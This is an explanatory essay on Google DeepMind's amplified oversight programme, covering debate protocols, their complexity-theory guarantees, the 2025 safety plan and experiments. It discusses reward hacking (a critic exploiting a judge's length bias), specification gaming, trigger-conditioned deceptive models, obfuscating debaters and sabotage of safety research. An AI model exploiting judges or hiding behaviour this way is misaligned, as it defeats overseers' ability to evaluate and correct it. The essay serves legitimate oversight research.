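# Google DeepMind's amplified oversight programme: between worst-case proofs and experimental evidence

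## What problem does amplified oversight address, and by what standards can it be judged?

Amplified oversight is Google DeepMind's name for methods in which AI systems help a weaker overseer judge the output of a stronger AI system. Researchers elsewhere mostly call this scalable oversight. DeepMind has concentrated on one such method, debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge whose verdict sets their rewards in training. Its researchers prove theorems about the rules of debate and run experiments in which weak language models judge or train stronger ones. Because the theorems describe idealised debaters and the experiments use the models available at the time, it is far from obvious how much either supports the other.

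### Why training needs a judge, and how the judge fails

A large language model first learns to predict text, and the resulting behaviour is often not quite what its developers want. So they train it further, which requires a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. On some tasks a program can supply this signal, for example by comparing the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known answer. On others, people write examples of good behaviour and the model learns to imitate them. Rating outputs is quicker than writing examples, so developers also ask people to compare the model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training then makes highly rated outputs more likely. If a language model replaces the human raters, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

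Training of this kind raises the score, but it improves quality only as far as the score tracks quality. If a judge makes the same mistake repeatedly, the model under training will eventually produce the outputs that trigger it, because those outputs score highly. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bragging and misleading the user as behaviours that judges tend to reward by mistake. The problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model, which is to be expected if each generation of models helps to train the next. It is also hard to notice. On a task without known answers, such as summarising the long record of what a coding agent did, the developers see the reward rising but have no independent measure of quality to check it against.

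*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that the contract does what the client wanted, and their work would give the developers only one label for one training example. Lawyers who skim the contract instead can miss small errors with serious consequences. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which uses an earlier form of the example, notes that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Lawyers who skim will also reward contracts that look right to someone skimming, and the model will learn to write contracts of that kind.

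Time is the obstacle in the contract example, but in other cases the obstacle is the human's ability to judge. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that even Go experts did not realise how good Move 37 was when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first played it. An expert scoring the program's moves might well have given that one a low score. DeepMind's stated aim, which covers both obstacles, is feedback as good as a human would give if they understood all of the system's reasons and could reflect without limit.

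### The debate game

Suppose the developers train a second model to find flaws in contracts. It points to a few lines, and the lawyer reads them and decides whether they defeat the client's purpose. The lawyer can check the flaw in minutes, even though finding it meant searching thousands of pages. Most of the hope behind amplified oversight rests on this difference in effort.

But the critic may be wrong, or may have learned to raise objections that merely sound good. The lawyer then needs help judging the critique, and after that perhaps the reply to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, turned this regress into a game. Two copies of a model each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most true and useful things. The game is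 zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistake pass.

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. At this point the judge would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The complete tree of arguments and counter-arguments may be enormous, but the judge sees only one path through it, and that path is informative only if both debaters chose their moves well. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur could not assess the moves but can count the score at the end.

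*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides a second example, which shows how a debate narrows. One debater submits a large software change, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first debater defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to an outside library, saying that the library behaves differently. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A human can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

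Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope training will reach an equilibrium where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because lying loses. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They doubt that real systems will meet these conditions, and instead study protocols with a single untrusted AI. Their point about truthfulness is a fair warning, but Irving and colleagues did not assume an honest debater. They intended the incentives to produce one, and later theorems and experiments address whether they do.

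To find out whether the opponent in a debate contributes anything, experimenters need a version without one. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer and the judge may question it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had the consultant defend the correct answer half of the time and the wrong answer the other half. They meant this as a pessimistic picture of RLHF, in which the rater cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Consultancy is a low bar, because a judge who believed every consultant would be right half of the time, and the researchers themselves call it a baseline that is probably weak. So they also had the judge answer without AI help. That comparison is more telling, because debate amplifies oversight only if the judge does better with it than alone.

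### The vocabulary of the proofs

The theorems about debate borrow their terms from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. Debate has two provers, and the judge takes the verifier's part. Let Alice argue for "yes" and Bob for "no". Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023 defined two properties of such a protocol, each with a number attached:

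- Completeness *c*: whenever the true answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness *s*: whenever the true answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps Alice's probability of winning down to *s* or less, whatever Alice does.

The definition requires *c* to lie above one half and *s* below it. Any fixed gap is enough, because the judge can repeat the debate and go with the majority. If *c* is two thirds, the majority of 101 independent debates goes against an honest Alice less than one time in a thousand. "Whatever Bob does" includes a Bob with unlimited computing power. Both properties are necessary, because a judge could be perfectly sound but useless by rejecting everything, or perfectly complete but dangerous by accepting everything.

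Irving and colleagues described how hard a question a judge can settle in this way by analogy to complexity classes, which sort problems by the resources an algorithm needs to solve them. P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It stands for tasks that the overseer can do unaided. NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. For example, a filled-in sudoku is easy to check. NP corresponds to ordinary human rating, where people recognise a good output that they could not have written.

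PSPACE is much larger, as far as anyone knows. It contains every question that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, such as how to play perfectly in a version of Go with a limit on turns. Debate is linked to PSPACE because the debaters alternate moves. When each makes one statement, Alice wins if there is some statement *x* such that for every reply *y* the judge says "yes". Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every", and polynomially many rounds are enough to express any PSPACE question. The 2018 paper uses this to prove that ideal debaters can settle any such question before a polynomial-time judge. It adds that these arguments "are analogies only", since nobody expects a trained model to solve everything in PSPACE.

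Nobody can write human judgement down as an algorithm, so theorists often represent it as an oracle, a black box that answers any query in one step. Each query the judge makes to the oracle represents asking a human rater, so the number of queries measures how much human labour a protocol would need.

### Two standards

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a protocol works against any strategy a dishonest AI could use. A single counterexample that meets those assumptions refutes the guarantee, however rare or contrived it is.

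Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, has turned this strict standard into a research method. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between thinking of a plausible way to train a safe AI and thinking of a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. One such story is enough to rule out the training method. He first rules out training on human feedback. In his story, an AI plans by predicting what its cameras will show, and people rate the predicted videos. A plan that secretly hacks the cameras can produce a video that people rate higher than that of any honest plan, so the AI picks it. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, and thinks it likely only "eventually". The story still rules out the training method because it is consistent with what we know about the world.

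In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe their method as a contest between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train a model to report what it knows. The breaker describes a situation in which the trained model would give a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better. The builder must then either argue that the situation is implausible or start again with a new proposal. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, conceded in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". They still matter because a technique that works on human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. Christiano, Cotra and Xu apply the same strict standard to debate. They believe that even if debate produced honest and capable assistants, a model could still pick up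 knowledge in training that the assistants could not practically pass on to humans.

Christiano's test and a theorem about debate are slightly different worst-case standards. Christiano does not expect a literal proof of safety, and would accept convincing arguments plus years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure story. A theorem covers every strategy, including those nobody has imagined, but only within a mathematical model. Even if the proof is correct, real judges and debaters may not satisfy its assumptions.

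The other standard is empirical adequacy, which a method meets by working well enough in tests on the models and tasks that matter, without a proof. How well it must work depends on the stakes, and deciding which tasks matter is even harder. Experimenters need known answers to measure success, but amplified oversight is meant for tasks where nobody has the answers. They also have to imitate an overseer who is less capable than the system being overseen, either by hiding information from the judge or by using a weaker model as judge. Shah and colleagues see drawbacks in both approaches, because the gap between humans and a future superhuman system may not resemble either one.

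A debate protocol can have a worst-case guarantee and still be worthless in practice. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. One debater, Alice, states the total and also the totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, names it. Alice splits that half in two, Bob chooses again, and after *n* rounds a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. No dishonest strategy can beat an opponent who knows the true counts, so the protocol has its worst-case guarantee. But an honest Alice has to know the exact total before the first round, and the best algorithm that the paper cites needs roughly 2 to the power *n*/2 steps. For *n* = 200, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would take about forty thousand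 years, so a real model playing Alice will open with a wrong number every time.

In an easier version of the test, the range stops at one million, Bob drops out, and the judge accepts any total within one per cent of a textbook estimate. If the models tested either count correctly or miss by a wide margin, the judge's verdict will be right in every trial, which is as good as an empirical result can be. But a model that reported 78,499 primes, one more than the true number, would also be accepted every time, so the rules do not guarantee a correct verdict.

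Something close to the second case has happened with real models. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that debate training on maths problems kept a weaker judge reliable for much longer than training without an opponent. But in preliminary runs without a word limit on critiques, the critic learned to win on almost all prompts by writing at great length, because the judge was biased towards long text. The researchers capped critiques at 150 words or fewer, which made the game balanced again. The cap blocks a strategy they had seen, but they cannot learn from a test how many others a stronger critic would find.

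### Who does the work

Most of this research comes from DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, which has a group working on amplified oversight. Rohin Shah is first author of the 2025 approach paper and a co-author of both experimental studies, whose first author is Zachary Kenton. Jonah Brown-Cohen leads the theoretical papers and is also a co-author of the experimental ones. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate while at OpenAI and worked on the 2023 theorems at DeepMind. Irving worked on prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2026 paper, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and has since moved to an organisation called Resolution. The 2026 paper also has co-authors from UC Berkeley and UT Austin.

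## What does DeepMind's 2025 safety approach ask of amplified oversight?

DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan is its fullest statement of what it wants from debate and similar methods. Shah and colleagues describe the plan as a research agenda for avoiding severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. To make the discussion concrete, they imagine an Exceptional AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults across many kinds of non-physical work. Amplified oversight is their first step against misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend.

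### From informed oversight to a single answer

"Knowingly" has a very broad sense here. A system knows any information it contains, including biases from training that it could not describe. If researchers could predict a fact from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), the model counts as knowing that fact. It does not count as knowing facts it has no access to. For example, if a user is at a funeral but has not said so, a model that jokes about death has made a mistake, and the plan leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering.

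This definition leads to a principle that Shah and colleagues call informed oversight. If the overseers know everything the system knew when it produced an output, and always judge correctly whether to endorse it, they can rule out misalignment, because they also know about any harmful reason behind the output. For instance, a system asked to list the main side effects of a plan it has proposed might leave out a harmful one, but a fully informed overseer would know about both the side effect and the decision to hide it.

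Informed oversight of everything a system might do is a very ambitious goal, so amplified oversight covers only one input and the system's output for it. DeepMind wants the feedback on this pair that a human would give if they understood all the system's reasons and could reflect without limit.

The two parts of this definition require different kinds of help. Understanding the reasons requires getting information out of the system, and a second copy of the same model can help because it has the same knowledge. Reflection depends on the human, who may be tired or prejudiced even when fully informed. DeepMind proposes breaking each hard question into easier ones that its researchers "hypothesize" humans can judge.

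The definition describes an ideal but sets no error rate below which oversight would be good enough. Nobody could directly measure how far a method falls short of that ideal, since the fully informed human with unlimited time does not exist.

The researchers also leave part of the problem unaddressed by narrowing informed oversight to single outputs. In one of their examples, a system writes code and earns a reward for every change that its developers deploy. Human programmers review the changes but miss some subtle faults, so the system learns to write mediocre tests and to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. This is specification gaming, harmful behaviour that the system learns because the training signal rewarded something its designers did not intend. Better feedback fixes this, because reviewers who understood everything the system knew about its own code would reject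 the shortcuts, and the system would no longer be rewarded for taking them.

Now suppose that the reviewers never err and deploy a change exactly when the code is good. A system that wants to write good code and one that wants its code deployed will behave identically during training and earn the same rewards. Their behaviour diverges only when circumstances change, for example when the developers give the system enough access to deploy code without review. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system has learned an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. An overseer with the complete understanding that the definition describes might still spot the wrong goal during training. But Shah and colleagues also allow for goals that become active only on unfamiliar inputs, and feedback on familiar inputs cannot correct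 those. They therefore rely on amplified oversight to deal with specification gaming and leave misgeneralised goals to other parts of the plan.

### Where the plan sets the bar

Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they want "anytime" mitigations, which a developer could put in place quickly if needed, and they concentrate on techniques that fit into the way companies already train models. The plan does not demand a worst-case guarantee. Its opening pages compare research that could offer stronger and more general theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time with research that is more ad hoc and empirical, with rough edges, but available sooner. They recommend some investment in slower work with a larger possible payoff, such as formal methods, as a complement to a developer's main approach.

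DeepMind's researchers give a further reason when they discuss stress tests. They would like theoretical guarantees that AI systems are beneficial, but the science of deep learning cannot yet provide them, and they are unsure whether a mathematical theory could ever cover something as open-ended as the real world. They propose instead that a red team (a group whose job is to break things) look for cases where an assumption of the plan fails. If a well-resourced and motivated team finds none, that is some evidence that the assumption holds. This test resembles the builder-breaker contest that Christiano, Cotra and Xu used in their work on eliciting latent knowledge, but it is easier to pass, because DeepMind's red team works mostly with existing models, while the breaker needs only a plausible story about a future one.

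The plan also limits how capable a system the method must handle. Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, which roughly means that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as developers gradually add computing power and research effort. If so, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and discover a false assumption before it becomes dangerous. The method then has to work only for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over "the next several scales", and it "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems" because researchers can replace it later.

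The team relies particularly on amplified oversight for concepts and abilities that people do not easily understand. It accepts "significant theoretical challenges in the worst case", citing Christiano, Cotra and Xu. But it expects overseers to manage systems moderately more capable than themselves, even if the same methods would fail with superintelligence. The passage gives little support for this expectation. It mentions "a number of advantages" that overseers have without naming them, and it does not specify how much more capable "moderately" allows.

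When Shah and colleagues write in the paper that "an intermediate approach is possible", they are discussing which risks to work on, not how rigorous an oversight protocol must be. A developer that waits for conclusive evidence of a severe risk may act too late, while one that prepares for every imaginable risk will waste effort on some that never arise. The intermediate approach is to work now on risks from capabilities that researchers can already foresee, and to defer the rest until more evidence is available.

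Readers therefore have to look to the plan's other passages for what it requires of oversight. Under those passages, good results on today's models are not enough, because the method must still work when the systems are somewhat stronger than their overseers, but a proof against every strategy is not required. The range between those two standards is wide, and two researchers who both accepted the plan could disagree about whether a given protocol had met its requirements.

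### Why debate is the main bet

Shah and colleagues intend to focus most heavily on debate because its theoretical properties let them study some aspects of oversight before superhuman systems exist, and language models let them try out other aspects in practice. They use the theory to design the rules of debate, hoping to find bad rules before a capable model exploits them. They do not intend to wait for a proof that a trained model is safe, so this use of theory is consistent with a plan that passes over theoretical guarantees because they may come too late.

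In that design work, the team reasons much as a worst-case theorist would. A debate is useless if some clever way of arguing beats a debater who tells the truth and explains it well. The honest debater must be able to answer bad-faith arguments with a feasible amount of work. Complexity theory can express this requirement precisely, so theorists can make progress on it without a superhuman debater to test. In 2025, the team still considered it a major open question whether lying is harder than telling the truth in a debate.

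The main alternative in the plan is weak-to-strong generalisation. Developers train the strong model on labels they know are flawed, hoping that it will learn the intended task without copying the mistakes. The strong model may already have learned the right concept in earlier training, so that even poor labels are enough to identify it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reports that Burns and colleagues found such an effect in 2023, though not on all tasks. The effect was stronger when an extra term in the training objective reinforced the strong model's confidence in its own predictions.

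Shah and colleagues say they are more hopeful about improving the feedback through debate than about understanding and controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it. Nobody yet has a good theory of how to train a model to generalise from weak labels in the desired way, whereas with debate they can at least study what the rules reward. They say they prefer debate because of what they currently believe about its theoretical properties. The experiments they review could hardly have justified the preference, since their results were mixed. Debate is a reasonable bet for a team that includes complexity theorists, but the bet depends on how well the theorems apply to the models.

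According to the plan, human judges have biases that more information does not remove. They tend to favour answers that agree with their own views, which may be one reason why trained models flatter users. They may also assume that longer answers are better when they are tired or cannot follow the content. Shah and colleagues suggest avoiding questions on which people are badly biased, or modelling the bias and correcting for it. The second idea is ambitious because it requires knowing how people err on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

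A more awkward difficulty is that a model may have reasons nobody can put into words. Suppose a model predicts from a medical scan that a patient will fall ill, based on thousands of faint statistical patterns that mean nothing to a doctor. Under the plan's definition, these patterns count as part of the model's knowledge, so ideal feedback would take them into account. But a debate consists of statements, and the judge learns very little if the opposing model can only say that its own patterns point the other way. The team accepts that oversight methods ought to handle such cases but offers no way for debate to do so. Weak-to-strong generalisation avoids this problem because it never requires the strong model to explain its reasoning.

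Choosing tasks for debate experiments is difficult. Debate should help most on problems with a large and complicated space of possible answers. If a task is too simple, ordinary human feedback already does well and debate adds nothing. If it is too hard, current models cannot argue about it competently and training fails to get started. Suitable tasks fall between these extremes, and they change with every new generation of models.

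### What the rest of the plan has to supply

Even perfect feedback on single outputs would take too many resources to collect for every output, and it would provide little information about situations that never arise in training. Shah and colleagues therefore add AI judges that take fewer resources to run. These judges decide the easy cases and pass the ones they are unsure about to amplified oversight, which therefore has to reach a verdict.

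Robust training, as DeepMind uses the term, widens the range of situations on which the model trains. Developers or other AI systems search for inputs on which the model behaves badly, obtain a verdict on its behaviour and train it to do better. Some bad behaviour would be very hard to find this way. For example, a deceptive model could behave well on every input except one that contained the prime factors of a particular huge number. The model could easily check the factors, but the developers could not compute them and so could never write that input. One proposed remedy is to construct the internal activations the model would have if the input contained the factors, and to train it on what it does next. If the model is still misaligned after robust training, the second line of defence is to treat it as an untrusted insider and limit the damage through monitoring and restricted access.

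The training methods also matter for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The simplest argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause severe harm, but Shah and colleagues warned that this might soon stop applying. Amplified oversight would contribute mainly to what they call an "incentives" argument. A developer would argue that training rewarded the intended goal and never rewarded deception, so the resulting model should be pursuing that goal. A theorem about debate could support the claim about rewards by showing that honesty is the winning strategy. To support the conclusion about the model's goal, a developer would also have to show that training covered enough of the situations the system might meet for the intended behaviour to generalise, which the researchers do not know how to do. They expect that an incentives argument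 might not make a complete safety case, though it could let developers rely less on other arguments.

The second line of defence could not replace amplified oversight in aligning the models that do safety research. If AI progress speeds up, the researchers expect earlier AI systems to help align later ones, which they call bootstrapping. A misaligned model might sabotage this work instead of doing its best, and novel safety research may be hard for anyone to check. Bootstrapping also makes the "moderately stronger" condition easier to accept. A human working with the previous generation of AI would oversee each new system, so oversight would have to bridge the gap between two generations rather than the gap between an unaided human and a superhuman machine. This works only if each generation is properly aligned and the next is not too far ahead of it, which is another reason the plan relies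 on continuity.

### Has AI progress used up the range?

Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities improve continuously with inputs, mainly computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily with calendar time. They allow for sudden improvements that are not too large or too frequent and are confined to a narrow skill. They point out that big jumps have been rare in technologies that many people are working to improve. Average scores across broad sets of AI tests have also been fairly predictable. When researchers extrapolated across a tenfold increase in training compute, their forecasts were off by at most 20 percentage points. That is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 60 per cent could turn out to be 40 or 80. The team also searched for individual tasks on which a larger model had gone from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct, and found only a few.

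Progress can be smooth and still too fast for people to react. In the 2025 podcast episode *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, the host, Daniel Filan, objected that people need time to run an experiment, think about the result and build a fix. If AI systems do the research, the inputs to progress could double within days. Albanie, a co-author of the plan who worked mostly on its assumptions, replied that the company would have to reassess the risks at shorter and shorter intervals, with AI doing much of the safety work, and that development would have to stop if the mitigations could not keep up. This reply is consistent, but it makes continuity much less reassuring, because a leap that took a week could still count as smooth if enough automated research went into it.

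How much of the planned range has been used up since April 2025 depends on the measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional hardware, grows about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then rounds the result, 11.25, down to ten. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of about 46 in the twenty months to December 2026. If the factor for algorithms is six instead of three, a higher estimate that the report also cites, the growth is about 180-fold.

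The 2025 plan does not define its "next several scales". If a scale means a tenfold increase, roughly two have passed in under two years, which is much of the range but not all of it. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute might grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, which would probably exceed any meaning of "several".

In some fields, AI systems have already passed the level of ability that the plan used as its illustration. The same report lists a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. AI systems have also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Another AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and Scott Aaronson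 reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had worked through and understood the proof. No human mathematician had achieved any of these results, so the 99th percentile of skilled adults is no longer the relevant comparison in mathematics.

But these achievements are less of a test of amplified oversight than they might seem. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and the plan treats oversight by debate as unnecessary where a program can verify the answer. The harder test is whether people can still judge AI work in fields that lack such a checker, like legal drafting or safety research, and the mathematical results don't show whether they can.

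AI systems also haven't clearly reached the plan's level across a wide range of work. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Financial Times, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg argued in September 2026 that it was too early to declare AGI. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and its president had announced that the AGI era had begun. Legg doubted that the model met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. Legg co-authored the 2025 plan and is chief AGI scientist at DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI, so he is not neutral, but his point about breadth is fair.

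Compute and test scores may also fail to reflect changes that matter to an overseer. In an essay summarised by 凤凰网科技, Shah and the DeepMind researcher Anca Dragan described a worrying decline in the transparency of Astra's reasoning. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, explains that people can read a model's written chain of thought and watch it for scheming and deception. This gives overseers an easy way to see the reasons that amplified oversight is supposed to uncover. If models write down less of their reasoning, debate has to uncover more of it, even if the models are equal in ability.

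Continuity is also of little use unless somebody can extrapolate the trend. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) said that it was hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is difficult to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra's complaint is about forecasting risk and does not contradict the claim that capabilities grow smoothly, but it casts doubt on the plan's inference that researchers will therefore see the deferred dangers coming.

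DeepMind has begun to study superintelligence, the largest topic it deferred in its 2025 safety approach. Shah and colleagues left the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, arguing that nobody yet knew what capabilities it would have. Two of those colleagues, Legg and Albanie, also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which maps routes to superintelligence and the bottlenecks along them. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) describes the subject as moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and questions of governance. Mapping the routes does not mean that mitigations are ready, but it suggests that DeepMind cannot defer these risks much longer, and the 2025 plan always expected the deferral to end at some point.

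The 2025 plan also sets aside goal drift, in which a model reasons so powerfully while working on a task that it forms new concepts and its goals change with them. Shah and colleagues judged this remote partly because AI systems were poor at learning new skills on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3 per cent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, put GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 per cent. One reason for the deferral therefore no longer holds, and Shah and colleagues had themselves asked for this ability to be watched closely. A high score on puzzles does not show that a model's goals shift as it thinks, however, and the plan gave a second reason for doubt, based on how little step-by-step computation current model designs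 allow. Goal drift matters particularly for debate, because even accurate feedback during training would not constrain a model that changed its goals afterwards.

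## What did the first debate theorems prove?

In its 2025 plan, DeepMind favours debate largely because of its theoretical properties, which rest on two results. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a narrower class of questions, an honest debater can win with roughly the computing power the task itself requires.

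### One path through a tree of arguments

The judge in a debate hears only a tiny part of what the debaters could have said. To see why this can be enough, take a debate with three statements. Alice argues for "yes" and opens with argument A or argument B. Bob argues for "no" and raises one of two objections. Alice then picks one of two replies, and the judge gives a verdict. There are eight possible debates:

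| Alice opens with | Bob raises | Verdict after reply 1 | Verdict after reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | objection 1 | yes | no |
| A | objection 2 | no | no |
| B | objection 1 | no | yes |
| B | objection 2 | yes | no |

Alice loses if she opens with A, because Bob can raise objection 2 and neither of her replies wins. If she opens with B, she has a winning reply to either objection. The theorem concerns questions whose correct answer is "yes" exactly when Alice can force a "yes" in this way, so the answer here is "yes".

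Two perfect debaters will play B, then one of the objections, then the reply that defeats it. The judge evaluates one of the eight possible endings. Only three of the eight lead to a "yes", so debaters choosing at random would usually have produced a "no". The "yes" verdict is informative only because a strong opponent tried to prevent it and failed. With twenty statements and two options for each, there are 1,048,576 possible debates, and the judge still evaluates only one.

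A tree of this kind can express any PSPACE question. Irving and colleagues complete the proof by observing that perfect play gives the right answer if the judge is the algorithm that evaluates the endings.

They also describe a more concrete version for long computations, which uses the same halving as their prime-counting example. Suppose a program runs for 2ⁿ steps but its whole memory fits on a page. Alice states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. After *n* rounds, Alice and Bob disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out.

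### What the 2018 theorem takes for granted

The small tree also shows how the theorem can fail in practice. If Alice opens with A by mistake, Bob wins even though the answer is "yes". Finding the right opening may require searching the entire tree, so the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In the halving game, an honest Alice must run all 2ⁿ steps before her first statement.

The judge must also give the right verdict at the end of the debate. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects Alice's second reply to objection 1 after opening B. Only one verdict in the table has changed, but Bob can now win by raising objection 1. Rare mistakes matter more in a debate than in a survey average because the opponent looks for them.

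Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they had modelled judges as limited but free of error. Their theorem also allows the judge to be chosen to suit each question, whereas developers have to work with the human raters they can find. They suggested that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' own capacity limits what debate can do, but they left open whether people reach that level.

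Another weakness of halving is that every step must have a single correct outcome. If the program tosses coins, a dishonest Alice can choose how they land. Each step then looks plausible, but the end result may be something that would almost never occur by chance. Fixing all the coin tosses in advance would make the proof work, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real models could learn to play that version.

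### Cross-examination

Researchers at OpenAI found a more practical problem when they ran debates between people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about tricky physics questions. The researchers wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes, but dishonest debaters often avoided being caught by keeping their terms vague.

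One of these debates was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, which it does not. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the opponent could pick the meaning of "the iceberg" that made that step true. Explaining the trick used up the judge's limited attention and did not work reliably.

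Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The honest debater asks whether "displacement" includes the air. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it cannot tailor its answer. If the copies always give the same answer, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If the answers differ, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge. Human debaters cannot be copied, so the team devised substitutes, such as pairs in which one partner waits outside the room. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that copying is easy with language models, because developers can query the same model with the later messages removed.

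A small experiment in the 2018 paper had already suggested that commitment helps the honest debater. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest program won on 88.9 per cent of the images. When the liar did not have to commit and won on any wrong guess by the judge, the figure fell to 74.4 per cent. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Commitment made a large difference, though this is a toy problem without language.

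In theory, cross-examination expands the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have proofs, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. It includes all of PSPACE, and theorists generally expect it to be larger.

The extra power comes from letting the judge rely on an object too large for anyone to show. For example, Alice might claim that a sudoku-like puzzle with 2²⁰⁰ cells, whose clues follow from a short rule, has a solution. In an ordinary debate, she could invent the contents of each cell when Bob asked about it, choosing them to fit the cells already mentioned. Under cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about one cell and another copy about a second cell in the same row. The copies can be sure of agreeing only if they answer from one fixed grid. If the puzzle has no solution,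 every grid breaks a rule somewhere, and Bob shows the judge the cells that clash.

Bob still needs unlimited computing power to find them. Cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of itself, while staying consistent with its other copies. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

### An honest debater with limited computing power

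In doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, the honest debater no longer has unlimited computing power. It must run in polynomial time and still beat a dishonest opponent who has no such limit. The judge must use far less computation than either debater, ideally asking people a constant number of questions however long the task is. In slides for a 2024 conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues justified the change on the grounds that human judgement is noisy and expensive and that real debaters have limited computing power.

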